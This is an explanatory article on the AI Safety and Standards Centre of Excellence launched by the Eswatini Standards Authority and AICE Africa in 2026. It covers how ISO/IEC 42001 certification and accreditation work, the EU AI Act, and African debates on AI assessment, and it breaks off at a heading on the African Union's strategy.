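# The AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Eswatini

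## What was launched in Mbabane in October 2026

The Eswatini Standards Authority and AICE Africa launched the AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence as a joint initiative on 27 October 2026 in Mbabane, the capital of Eswatini, a kingdom in southern Africa. The Authority is the country's national standards body, and AICE Africa is an artificial intelligence company and training centre in Nairobi. They want the Centre to make African institutions better able to assess, govern and certify AI systems. If it succeeds, a bank that uses AI to screen loan applications, or a ministry that uses a chatbot to answer citizens' questions, could have its system examined in Africa by people who know the conditions in which it is used.

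Eswatini, known as Swaziland until 2018, has just over a million people, and its standards body has so far dealt mainly with goods and factories. Most of what the partners hope to do has not happened yet. The testing laboratory is still a proposal, and they have agreed only to explore offering certification.

The main account of the launch is allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026), a reprint of an article by Phidel Kizito of the Nairobi broadcaster Capital FM. Kizito reported that the centre would develop technical skills, help businesses and public institutions adopt AI, and set up the laboratory to evaluate AI systems under local conditions. The concerns behind the centre are data protection, reliability, accountability and the risks of automated decisions, so "safety" has its everyday sense here. The article does not mention losing control of very advanced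 AI, which many AI safety researchers have in mind when they use the word.

In the article's headline, the partners are "to Establish" a centre, but in its first sentence they "have launched" one. A second Kenyan journalist, Juliet Omelo, used "launches" in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*. The summary of that article lists the aims as responsible adoption of AI by African businesses, stronger consumer protection and less dependence on outside assessments. Both verbs are defensible, because the partners have begun and named a programme of work but have yet to establish the facilities that the name suggests.

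### Standards, certificates and accreditation

The announcement relies on some terms from the trade of standards bodies, and outsiders easily confuse two of them, certification and accreditation.

A *standard* is an agreed document that sets requirements or gives guidance, on anything from cement strength to office management. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. *The Standards and Quality Act 2003* (Swaziland Government Gazette, 2003) governs standards in Eswatini and requires each one to have consensus and the approval of the Authority's council. The responsible minister may then, on the council's recommendation, make a standard for a commodity mandatory, with at least two months' notice. The Act defines "commodity" widely enough to include a "system", but it is legally unclear whether that covers AI software, since the goods the Act names are things like food and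 drugs.

A *management system* is the set of policies, roles, procedures and checks an organisation uses to run part of its work. In a food factory, it would cover who reads the cold-store thermometer, how often, where they record the reading, and who acts when it is too high.

*Certification* is a written statement by an independent body that an organisation, a product or a person meets a standard. *Accreditation* is formal confirmation that a certification body or a laboratory is competent and impartial for a stated scope of work. SADCAS is the accreditation body that serves the member states of the Southern African Development Community. Its *Certificate of Accreditation* (2022) confirms that the Authority may certify quality management systems under SADCAS's conditions. SADCAS checks the Authority, the Authority audits a factory, and the factory shows its certificate to customers. Accreditation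 for one kind of certificate does not cover other kinds, and the Authority's does not cover AI.

### The Eswatini Standards Authority

The 2003 Act created the Authority as the Swaziland Standards Authority. Older documents abbreviate its name to SWASA, and newer ones to ESWASA. It is a public enterprise that can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. According to the U.S. Commerce Department's *Eswatini Country Commercial Guide*, it comes under the Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Trade. Its certification service has an address on an industrial estate in Matsapha, not in Mbabane, where the launch took place.

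The Act gives the Authority many functions, most of them involving physical things. It is to test local and imported goods, calibrate precision instruments, control the use of certification marks, write standards and carry out educational work. It may also assess quality systems, and examine or test a class of commodity at anyone's request. None of these functions mentions software, but the first, promoting standards and quality in industry, commerce and the public sector, is broad enough to cover an AI centre.

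The government has firm control over the institution. A public officer chairs the council, up to four more public officers sit on it, and industry and commerce have at most three seats. The minister appoints the members and may give the council general or specific directions. This arrangement is ordinary for a state standards body, but it will become more delicate if the centre has to assess an AI system that the government has bought.

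Section 22 of the *Standards and Quality Act, 2003* (2003), available in the country's online legal database, EswatiniLII, limits the legal protection that a certificate gives a business. Nobody gains a claim against the Authority or the government merely because a commodity complies with a standard or carries a certification mark. If the same rule applied to AI, a person harmed by a certified system could not sue the Authority merely because the system bore its mark.

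The Authority is small and relies on neighbouring countries. According to the U.S. Commerce Department, it had developed or adopted close to 300 standards, including seven awaiting publication for use in 2023. Where Eswatini has no standard, the Authority helps companies get one from a neighbouring country's standards body, and local firms most often use South African standards. Small businesses know little about standards or their benefits. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) lists Eswatini's standards body as a correspondent member, a class below full membership. The Authority could still have a role in AI, but the centre will have to promote AI standards to many firms that have not yet taken an interest in ordinary standards.

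Ncamiso Mhlanga was country director of the charity WaterAid for seven years before becoming the Authority's executive director. Mdluli, in *Ncamiso Mhlanga is new ESWASA director*, reported that the commerce minister, Manqoba Khumalo, had appointed him. Mhlanga holds a master's degree in water resources management from the University of Dar es Salaam and a first degree in agriculture from the University of Eswatini. Khumalo praised his fundraising record and credited him with investment projects worth more than 200 million emalangeni (the local currency). That record may matter as much as a technical background for a centre that will need outside funds. At the launch, Mhlanga argued that as businesses and public services come to run on AI, "standards bodies must be able to assess it".

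### AICE Africa and John Kamara

AICE stands for Artificial Intelligence Centre of Excellence. Accounts of when it began differ by about a year. TechMoran's *Artificial Intelligence Centre Of Excellence Meet to build Capacity* (2021) dates its start to August 2020. *Kenya's AICE to train 1000 AI engineers in 3 years*, a profile of the data scientist Claire Matuka, says she founded it that September with John Kamara, Carol Muchemi and Natasha Ochiel. The Milken Institute's biography *John Kamara* lists him as founder and chief executive since 2019. The institute, an American think tank, notes that its speakers supply these biographies and that it does not verify them.

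In *AI Centre OF Excellence*, its listing on the African start-up website VC4A, the company says it trains people and does academic research, develops AI products, and sells AI services to clients in various industries. The Matuka profile reports that in AICE's first months, Ada Labs Africa, a Nairobi incubator, was funding it, and AICE was supplying AI services to other start-ups in the incubator, including the health-records company Afya Rekod. Kamara founded Afya Rekod and was chief executive of Ada Labs.

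AICE Africa's training record is the most relevant to Eswatini, because the company's job in the partnership is to pass on skills. Its first course began in January 2021 with 30 students from Kenya, who spent four months on Python programming, data preparation, machine learning and neural networks. Kamara told TechMoran that the aim was to train 1,000 AI engineers in three years. By June 2021, the company had a partnership with the chip maker Nvidia and a larger target (date from Olukotun, 2021, *Ada Labs Africa and AI Center of Excellence Lead Next Generation*). Bizcommunity's *Ada Labs, AICE partner with Nvidia to develop AI skills in Africa* gives the new target as more than 4,000 engineers in five African cities over three years, starting with a class of 40 in Nairobi.

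Both periods ran out in 2024. Kamara's Milken Institute biography includes a claim to one of the largest AI talent structures on the continent but no count of graduates, so it doesn't show how close the company came to either figure. The courses taught programmers and statisticians to build AI systems. The new task of auditing systems built by others, and defending the verdict, requires a different skill, and these accounts of AICE Africa describe no work in auditing, certification or independent testing.

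Kamara has many other posts. He is chief AI futurist at Equity Group Holdings, the parent of a Kenyan bank. The bank's chief executive, James Mwangi, told AICE's first meeting for business leaders in 2021 that algorithms processed 93 per cent of its loans, the sort of automated decision that worries regulators. Kamara also founded Adanian Labs, which seems to be Ada Labs under a later name. According to his biography, it has supported more than 60 start-ups in five countries. The Milken Institute also lists him as a board member of the Machine Intelligence Institute of Africa, and ITWeb (2025), a South African technology publication, reports that he advises multinational companies on AI in emerging markets.

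Kamara's argument for the centre predates it. In an interview for ITWeb's *Africa needs to create its own AI path*, he urged Africans to work out what they want from AI before they go too far in "the rhetoric of the West". His chief worry then was jobs for the young, and he did not discuss testing or certification. At the launch, he applied the same theme to assessment, saying in remarks carried by allAfrica that Africans who want sovereignty over AI need their own institutions that can "evaluate, govern and improve" the AI they rely on.

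### The programme in its announced order

According to allAfrica, the Authority provides institutional leadership, knowledge of standards and coordination within the country, while AICE Africa provides knowledge of AI governance, technical implementation, programme development and skills transfer. Their skills appear complementary, since the Authority knows how to audit and AICE Africa knows how to build AI. They will still have to work together to develop the ability to test AI systems and vouch for the results.

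They are starting inside the Authority, with what Mhlanga called "our own internal transformation" and the development of the staff who will carry on the work. The main project at this stage is EswasaOne, an AI platform now in development. The partners intend it to combine standards information, certification and inspection processes, and the Authority's internal management. It is meant to have a conversational interface, so that a bottling company, for example, could ask in ordinary language which standard applies to its water. It is also meant to have automated workflows, which would presumably move applications between staff without paper.

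EswasaOne is a sensible project for a small public body with many forms to process, but it is different from AI safety work. It would make the Authority a user of AI, and the staff would learn a good deal from that, including how a system can give wrong answers confidently. A wrong answer about a standard could cause a manufacturer to lose a shipment. If the software went beyond moving files and began recommending who passes an inspection, it would be an obvious first candidate for assessment. Kizito's article does not mention any plan to assess it, or which AI model it will use.

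The next stage is professional training for standards officers, auditors, regulators and technical staff. The partners expect universities and training institutions to help with research and teaching. Services to industry follow, which Kizito describes only in general terms as support for businesses and public institutions in adopting AI. Standards bodies are familiar with the difficulty of deciding whether a centre that advises a company should also certify it. Regional cooperation is the last stage and the only one with a date. The partners plan to hold an AI Safety and Standards Summit in Mbabane in July 2027. The article names no other government or standards body as a participant.

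The laboratory has no fixed place in this sequence. The partners want it to assess AI systems against recognised international standards and to take account of African languages, datasets, infrastructure and social conditions. They plan for the centre as a whole to draw on ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system, and ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on AI risk.

The partners will explore certification, but they made it conditional on validated assessment methods, qualified personnel and suitable accreditation. A method is validated when someone has shown that it measures what it is meant to measure, and that two competent assessors using it on the same system will reach much the same result. Accreditation can hardly come first, because an accreditation body will want to see the methods and the people before it confirms anything. The partners deserve credit for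 this caution, since a standards body could have issued an AI certificate much sooner and left buyers to judge its value themselves.

| Under way | Planned | Only to be explored |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the Authority's internal operations | Training for standards officers, auditors, regulators and technical staff | Certification services |
| Development of the EswasaOne platform | Services to businesses and public institutions | |
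| | Regional cooperation, with a summit in Mbabane in July 2027 | |
| | Research and testing laboratory, still a proposal | |

Everything in the first column concerns the Authority's own modernisation. The other two columns contain the work that would justify the word "safety" in the centre's name, which is examining AI systems that affect the public.

### What the partners have not disclosed

The partners have not disclosed the centre's budget, staff numbers or legal form, or the terms of their contract. They have also not given a date for the laboratory.

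"Centre of excellence" is not a legal form. The centre might be a department of the Authority, a separate company or just the name of a joint programme, and its legal status determines who would sign certificates and answer complaints about them. One provision of the 2003 Act may apply. It lets the council, with the minister's approval, use outside bodies, including foreign ones, to perform any of the Authority's functions "for a specific period of time". If AICE Africa carried out tests or audits in the Authority's name, rather than only training the people who do, the arrangement would seem to need that approval and an end date. The partners have not said whether they have sought approval.

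The contract also matters because Kamara's stated purpose is to reduce Africa's reliance on external institutions, and a Kenyan company is external to Eswatini, though nearer than most. Unless the contract hands over the code of EswasaOne and the methods of the future laboratory, along with the skills to maintain them, the Authority could become as dependent on Nairobi as it might have been on London or Geneva. It is also unclear who pays AICE Africa, and whether the payment is a fixed fee or a share of what the centre later earns from training and certificates.

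Some of this may become public in the Authority's annual report. The Authority's financial year normally runs from 1 April to 31 March, so the 2026–27 report will be the first to cover the launch. The minister must lay that report before Parliament, and the council must then publish it. It must include a balance sheet and an audited statement of income and expenditure for the Authority as a whole, but the law does not require separate figures for a single project.

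## How AI certification works

The partners in Mbabane require validated methods, qualified people and suitable accreditation for certification. These requirements come from a system that standards bodies built for factories, offices and laboratories long before anyone applied it to AI.

### The chain of trust

AI certification starts with the committee that writes the standard. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on information technology, whose AI subcommittee wrote ISO/IEC 42001. National standards bodies send the experts and cast the votes. Eswatini is a correspondent member of ISO, so it has less say than a full member, but it can use the standard. ISO publishes and sells standards but does not issue certificates.

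Public or private certification bodies issue certificates after auditing the applicant. This is called third-party assessment because the auditor is neither the applicant nor one of its customers. The applicant pays the auditor, which is partly why there are strict rules on impartiality.

Anyone can issue a certificate, so accreditation bodies check the organisations that certify. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* names the two documents the Council uses for AI. ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for those that certify AI management systems. Singapore opened its programme in February 2025, when ISO/IEC 42006 was still a final draft. Accreditation assessors read a certification body's procedures and files and accompany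 its auditors to observe their work. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications of language models, dates the start of accredited AI certification to 2024–2025 and calls the evidence on adoption thin.

International agreements then allow the certificate to be recognised abroad. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another, and those that pass sign an arrangement to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. The International Accreditation Forum set up the arrangement for certification bodies, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation the one for laboratories. An investor in Frankfurt can check an unfamiliar certification body in southern Africa by looking up who accredited it and whether that accreditation body has signed the arrangement.

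Recognition between accreditation bodies has two limits that matter for a small country. The bodies recognise each other's work one scope at a time, so a body whose peers accept its work on quality management still needs their acceptance for AI management. Recognition also binds only the accreditation bodies, so a foreign bank or regulator may still ask for its own test.

### Four things an assessor can judge

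The centre's partners want African institutions to be able to certify AI systems, which could mean several things. Under ISO's general vocabulary, an assessor can judge almost anything to which requirements apply, including products, services, data, persons and organisations. CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, a 2025 draft of a European standard on quality management, repeats these examples. Four kinds of judgement are relevant to the centre, and each has its own rules for the assessor.

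| What the assessor judges | Rules for the assessor | What a good result means, for a model that scores loan applicants |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation's management system | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | The lender has policies, roles and checks for its AI that meet ISO/IEC 42001 |
| A product, process or service | ISO/IEC 17065 | A named version of the model meets a stated list of requirements |
| A sample or system under test | ISO/IEC 17025 | A competent laboratory measured, for example, the model's error rate on a stated set of data |
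| A person's competence | ISO/IEC 17024 | An auditor or analyst has shown the knowledge and skill that a scheme demands |

Product certification is a decision about whether a laboratory's measurements of a product are good enough. It requires a written list of requirements, evidence that the product meets them, and a way to keep the certificate accurate when the product changes. Keeping it accurate is difficult for AI because a supplier may release a new version within a month, and some systems keep learning while in use. Certifying a person requires assessing what that person can do, so a certificate of attendance from one of the centre's courses would not count as certification.

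ISO/IEC 42001, the standard that the partners have named, leads to a certificate for an organisation's management system, although an ordinary reader would probably take "certify AI systems" to mean product certification. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), such a certificate attests that the organisation has a documented and audited process for identifying and treating AI risks, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair.

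*CEDAR-42001* (2026), which deals with AI that controls physical machinery, also distinguishes conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 from the safety of the machine. Its method leaves the auditor's finding on the management system unchanged and adds a separate diagnosis of the machine's technical safeguards. The paper applies the method retrospectively to an incident involving a robotaxi from the American company Cruise.

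Organisations that sell certificates have some interest in staying vague about what certification shows. NSAI, Ireland's national standards authority and the counterpart of Eswatini's, advertises ISO/IEC 42001 certification as a sign that "your AI systems are governed with care". That is fair, since the audited lender or hospital is responsible for governing its systems. But NSAI also advertises that certification "ensures" the mitigation of ethical and fairness challenges, which an audit of procedures cannot guarantee.

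*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the ISO standard with the AI Assessment Catalogue of Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, which is used to assess the AI system itself. The catalogue works like a long questionnaire. An assessor examines one AI application's technical properties step by step and collects evidence to argue that it meets each requirement. The two approaches can also be combined. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) allows a product certification scheme to use an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating the same checks.

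### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, including sole traders. It has the same clause numbers and much of the same wording as ISO 9001, the quality management standard. This should help the Authority, because auditors who know one standard will find the other familiar.

The requirements are in Clauses 4 to 10. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* reproduces much of the text. Under Clause 4, an organisation must determine what its AI is for, whether it builds, supplies or uses the system, whose needs it must consider, and what the management system covers. It must also determine whether climate change is relevant, as ISO now requires in all its management standards. The choice of scope matters a great deal, because a bank may seek a certificate for its lending models and leave out its customer chatbot.

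Clause 5 makes top management responsible for adopting an AI policy, providing resources and giving named roles the authority to run the system. Clause 6 covers planning, including most of the thinking about risk. Clause 7 covers staff competence, communication and documents. Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out its plans and repeat its assessments. NIST, the American standards institute, matches these repeated assessments to the ongoing monitoring in its own AI risk framework. Clause 9 requires measurement, internal audits and management reviews, and Clause 10 requires the organisation to correct problems and remove their causes.

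#### Risk and impact

The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which may be good or bad. An organisation first sets criteria for separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then identifies risks, estimates their likelihood and their consequences for itself, individuals and societies, and compares the results with its criteria. The method must allow repeated assessments to give consistent and comparable results. Finally, the organisation chooses how to treat the risks, and designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

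The organisation makes the judgement at each of these steps. It must take account of the law and of people's needs, but the standard sets no maximum error rate or minimum fairness score, so two lenders could both conform while tolerating quite different rates of wrongful refusal.

An AI system impact assessment is a formal, documented process for identifying, evaluating and addressing a system's effects on individuals, groups and societies. A risk assessment might cover the money a lender could lose through a faulty scoring model, while an impact assessment would cover what happens to a farmer who cannot buy seed because the model rejected her loan application. A separate document, ISO/IEC 42005, provides a method for assessing the impact of an individual AI system. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that nobody can be certified against it.

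#### Controls and the statement of applicability

A control is any measure that keeps a risk in check or changes it, such as a rule that a loan officer must review certain refusals. According to the standard, controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". Its Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). Konfirmity, a compliance vendor, lists the nine subjects as AI policy, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the AI life cycle, data, transparency, use, and relations with third parties. Annex B gives guidance on implementing the controls. Annex C describes sources of AI risk, including model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes from what was reflected in the model's training data.

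Annex A is a reference list. The organisation decides which controls it needs to manage its risks, checks them against the annex for omissions, and adds its own controls if necessary. It records the outcome in a *statement of applicability*, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. For instance, a firm that buys a ready-made model might exclude some controls on development.

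This statement is the best guide to what a certificate covers, but outsiders seldom see it. *SECure* (2020), an early proposal for a social and environmental certificate for AI, observed that companies display the certification mark widely while the statement behind it is hard to obtain, and proposed making the statement part of the certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 only partly solves this problem. It requires the organisation to make its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", and the organisation is usually the first to decide what is appropriate.

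### Guidance on risk and rules for auditors

The other standard the partners named at the launch, ISO/IEC 23894, applies ISO's general advice on risk management to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to have a process for assessing AI risk, and its notes refer to ISO/IEC 23894 for how to run one. The guidance describes common sources of AI risk and relates risk management to the stages of a system's life, from design to retirement. The centre could teach from it and businesses could follow it, but no certification body can certify a business against it, because it contains no requirements.

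ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for auditors. ISO (2025) describes it as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for certification bodies and the accreditation bodies that assess them. The final draft from January 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets out these requirements and has the same main headings as the published edition.

The draft sets detailed rules on competence. A certification body must define what its people need to know about AI methods and terms, AI law, management system standards and the client's line of business. It must do this separately for those who review applications, those who audit, and those who review the audit report and decide on certification. The audit team must also understand the technical area, meaning both the type of AI (such as image recognition) and its use (such as fraud detection or health care). Because one person may not have all of this knowledge,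 the draft allows a body to assemble a group that does. This makes the rules easier for a small standards body to meet, though it still has to find and pay the group's members.

The draft requires certification bodies to hold insurance or an equivalent in proportion to their clients' turnover, and bars them from consulting for clients they certify. It also has an annex on audit time, to prevent bodies from winning business by offering audits too short to find problems. The calculation starts from the number of people who work on any stage of the AI's life cycle, regardless of the firm's total size. In NSAI's version, auditors then adjust the time for factors such as a regulated sector, a complex system, a sensitive use or reliance on outside suppliers.

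### An invented example: a lender in Mbabane

The lender and figures in this example are invented. The lender makes small loans to salaried workers, market traders and farmers. It has 80 employees, seven of whom work with an AI model bought from a supplier in Johannesburg. The model estimates how likely each applicant is to repay. It automatically rejects applicants with low scores and sends doubtful cases to a loan officer. A foreign investor has asked the lender for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

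**Preparation.** The lender compares its practices with the standard and spends six months closing the gaps. It limits its management system to consumer lending, leaving out a chatbot that reminds people of late payments. Its managers decide to accept a model that refuses up to 10 per cent of the applicants who would have repaid. That rate is hard to measure because refused applicants have no loan to repay. So the lender grants loans to a small random sample of the applicants the model would refuse, and an analyst counts each month how many repay.

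**Stage 1.** An accredited certification body bases the audit time on the number of people involved, which is seven, and adds more for a regulated sector, a sensitive use and an outside supplier. Its auditors then read the documents to see whether the lender is ready. They notice that the impact assessment treats all borrowers as one group, although farmers earn most of their money after the harvest and the model was trained mainly on data from people with monthly salaries. The lender revises the assessment before the next visit.

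**Stage 2.** Two months later, the auditors visit to check whether staff do what the documents describe. They interview the credit manager, sit with a loan officer, and follow a sample of applications from first score to final decision. They also ask for the monthly counts of wrongful refusals. The lender has only two, because the analyst who made them left in the spring and nobody took over.

This is a *nonconformity*, a failure to fulfil a requirement, here the requirement to monitor. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and otherwise minor. The auditors grade this one as major because a lender that has stopped counting cannot know whether it is within its own limit. The certification body must therefore verify the remedy before it grants a certificate, whereas a minor nonconformity would have needed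 only an acceptable plan to correct it. If the body cannot verify the remedy within six months of the end of Stage 2, it must repeat Stage 2.

The lender completes the missing counts, which corrects the immediate fault. It also takes *corrective action*, which removes the cause, by assigning the task to a post with a deputy so that the next resignation does not stop the work.

In the new counts, the model refuses 9 per cent of all applicants who would have repaid, which is within the limit, but 22 per cent of farmers who would have repaid. The lender records the finding, orders a loan officer to review every refusal of a farmer, and sets a limit of 15 per cent for that group. The auditors verify that the monthly counts have resumed, that the reviews take place, and that a manager has approved the new limit. They might ask why the limit is 15 per cent and not 10. If the lender can give reasons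 that fit its own policy and the law, the standard contains no figure that the auditors could use to overrule it.

A reviewer at the certification body who took no part in the audit reads the report and approves certification for three years. The certificate names the lender, the standard, the dates and the scope, which is the use of AI in consumer lending.

**Surveillance.** The auditors return each year for a shorter visit. In the first year, they find that the supplier has replaced the model with a new version, and they confirm that the lender repeated its risk assessment before switching. They also find that two new loan officers have had no training on the model, which is a minor nonconformity. By the second year, the lender has also begun to score small businesses. It must either have the auditors extend the certificate's scope to cover those loans or stop using the certificate to advertise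 them. If the lender had refused the visit, the certification body could have suspended the certificate.

**Renewal.** Before the three years are up, the auditors examine the whole management system again, including its record since the first certificate. If the lender passes, a new three-year cycle begins.

### What a borrower can conclude

Suppose that a maize farmer sees the certificate on the lender's wall after the model has refused her. She can reasonably conclude that:

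- the lender has people responsible for its AI and written rules for using it
- independent auditors checked a sample of the records and found no major failing left uncorrected
- the lender has considered how the model could harm individuals and groups
- auditors come back every year, and the lender can lose the certificate.

She cannot conclude that:

- her own score was right
- the model is as accurate for farmers as for salaried workers
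- the auditors tested the model themselves
- the lender has obeyed every law on credit and personal data
- the certificate covers the chatbot that will contact her if she ever does get a loan and pays late
- the certification body's insurance would compensate her, since the cover that ISO/IEC 42006 describes excludes product liability.

The most useful facts for her, the 22 per cent and 15 per cent figures, are in the lender's files. Because the decision affects her, she is an interested party under the standard and could ask for the AI policy and the list of controls. The certificate alone would not entitle her to the error rates.

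### Standing towards the EU AI Act in 2026

A certificate's value abroad also depends on foreign law, and the most demanding general law on AI is the European Union's AI Act. The Act regulates systems by risk and classes most systems that score individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. A provider can demonstrate compliance by following *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must then prove that the system falls short, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

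ISO/IEC 42001 does not carry that presumption. The Commission judged that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system that the Act requires, and asked for a new one. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC adopted the new standard, EN 18286, in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, it took legal effect on 14 October, 13 days before the launch in Mbabane.

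The 2025 draft of EN 18286 defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, including harm to fundamental rights, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 uses the neutral "effect of uncertainty". The draft defines quality as compliance with regulatory requirements, which leaves a provider less room to set its own quality standards. The provider must also determine which AI systems its quality management covers, which ties the paperwork more closely to particular products. An annex matches the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and a firm that already has an ISO/IEC 42001 management system will have done much of the work.

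The new standard, EN 18286, mainly supports Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, so its legal reach is narrower than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests when it says "This standard changes everything". The Commission has also asked for standards on data, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and other subjects. All of these were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated on 21 October 2026. Partly because of this delay, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

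CEN is also considering adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, with publication forecast for January 2028. The standard would provide a presumption of conformity only if the Commission also cited it in the Official Journal.

The hypothetical lender serves only people in Eswatini, so it does not need any of this, but its supplier in Johannesburg might. If the supplier sold the same model to a bank in Lisbon, the Act would apply to it as a provider, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Mbabane, however well accredited, would not by itself satisfy the Portuguese authorities.

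## Three views of what Africa needs

Portuguese authorities can judge a model from Johannesburg by European rules, but the Authority has no AI laboratory in which to judge a model that a Portuguese company sells to a hospital in Eswatini. Many people who write about AI policy in Africa object to this imbalance but disagree about the remedy.

The *local assessment view* is that African institutions must themselves be able to test and judge the AI used in Africa. The *common standards view* is that small countries gain most from shared international standards, pooled work and certificates that other countries recognise. The *sceptical view* is that standards and certificates do little for safety without direct testing, law and enforcement. A person or institution can hold parts of all three views, as the African Union does.

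### The local assessment view

John Kamara gave the shortest version at the launch in Mbabane, when he tied sovereignty over AI to institutions that can evaluate it. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. African banks, hospitals and governments increasingly depend on AI that foreign companies built.
2. Those companies tested it mainly on other people's languages, records and habits, so they may have missed faults that matter in Africa.
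3. An institution that cannot examine a system must take the word of the seller, or of a foreign assessor with other priorities.
4. Therefore African institutions must be able to test and judge these systems themselves.

Paulette Watson reached the same conclusion in *Who will decide whether AI is safe for Africa?* (2026), a column in the Ghanaian newspaper Business & Financial Times. Watson wants businesses as well as governments to be able to evaluate the technologies they depend on.

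The first premise is the easiest to support. *The illusion of African AI sovereignty* (Moloto, 2026) cites research showing that 80 to 90 per cent of Africa's cloud services come from foreign vendors. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers and about 2 per cent of its data centres. At a roundtable in February 2026, Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy for technology, warned that AI could leave Africa more dependent, with its data taken and the profits going elsewhere, according to the summary of his remarks in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026).

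These figures measure ownership, though, which a testing laboratory would not change. Segun and colleagues define technological sovereignty as control over one's own infrastructure and digital ecosystem. Kamara's centre would provide something smaller and cheaper, the ability to test models. An assessor in Mbabane could find a foreign model unfit for use in Eswatini and still have no African model to recommend in its place.

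#### An African agenda for AI safety

The paper by Segun and colleagues is the fullest statement of the local assessment view. Its 25 authors, most of them at African institutions, use "safety" far more broadly than the partners in Mbabane do, to cover serious threats from AI to people and the environment. They sort the risks into three groups, which they take from the *International AI Safety Report 2025*:

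- **Malicious use.** Fraudsters in Ghana use deepfakes to impersonate relatives and steal mobile money, and altered audio clips spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election. The authors also fear that governments with little tolerance for opposition will turn facial recognition against it.
- **Malfunction.** Developers train most leading models on Western data, and a credit model that ignores informal work may shut out people who could repay. Even a good diagnostic tool is unreliable in a clinic with frequent power cuts.
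- **Systemic risks.** Automation threatens the call-centre and entry-level jobs that several African countries had counted on for growth. Data centres need water in places that are short of it, and discarded hardware adds to the electronic waste that informal workers take apart by hand.

A laboratory like the one proposed for Mbabane would mostly help with AI systems that malfunction. It could measure how often a credit model wrongly refuses market traders, but it could not stop a fraudster who never seeks certification. The paper therefore supports the centre's laboratory less directly than its title suggests.

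Segun and colleagues also show how little work on AI safety African countries had done. They use the Global Index on Responsible AI from the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research organisation. The index's researchers looked for activity on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI in 41 African countries and found it in 11. A country counted if it had even one relevant government framework, government action or piece of work by a body outside government. Only Kenya had evidence of all three, and its framework was a digital master plan that called for a future AI plan. The researchers stopped collecting data in November 2023. The center's *GCG Annual Report* (2026) gave July 2026 as the launch date for the index's second edition.

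The authors propose five actions:

1. Base AI policy on human rights, starting with the people most exposed to harm.
2. Set up an African AI safety institute.
3. Teach the public about AI, from schoolchildren to policymakers.
4. Build an early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in more than 25 African languages.
5. Hold an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years.

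The forum would harmonise standards and negotiate with technology companies for the whole continent, which no small country could do well alone. Certification is not among the five actions.

#### The hub in Cape Town

People who hold this view already have one working institution, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the Global Center and the University of Cape Town run. AI4D, a network of AI research laboratories, announced the hub's launch in November 2025. Hub staff plan an honours course in AI safety, quarterly hackathons, a curriculum for diplomats, and workshops in red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). They also list research openings for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student.

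The hub's founders distinguish AI safety, making systems work reliably without causing harm, from AI security, defending them against deliberate attack. At the launch, the researcher Chinasa Okolo argued that Africans should define AI safety for themselves and not wait for outsiders to consider their needs. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center, was more cautious and wanted methods that "work with the resources that we have", according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025).

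Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's foreign ministry provide much of the hub's money. This does not make its research any less African, but the hub was founded to give Africa its own voice, and it will be in difficulty if those two governments change their aid budgets. The Mbabane centre may face the same problem.

The hub and the Mbabane centre could help each other. Researchers in Cape Town could develop and validate tests, and the Authority's auditors could learn to apply them. A university can also publish an awkward result more easily than a state body can, provided the funders don't interfere.

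The same people appear throughout this literature. Adams was a lead drafter of the African Union's AI strategy, the second author of *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* and, through the Global Center, a founder of the hub. Several of her co-authors have made related proposals elsewhere. The agreement among these documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent ones, although the view they share may well be correct.

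#### The African Union's strategy

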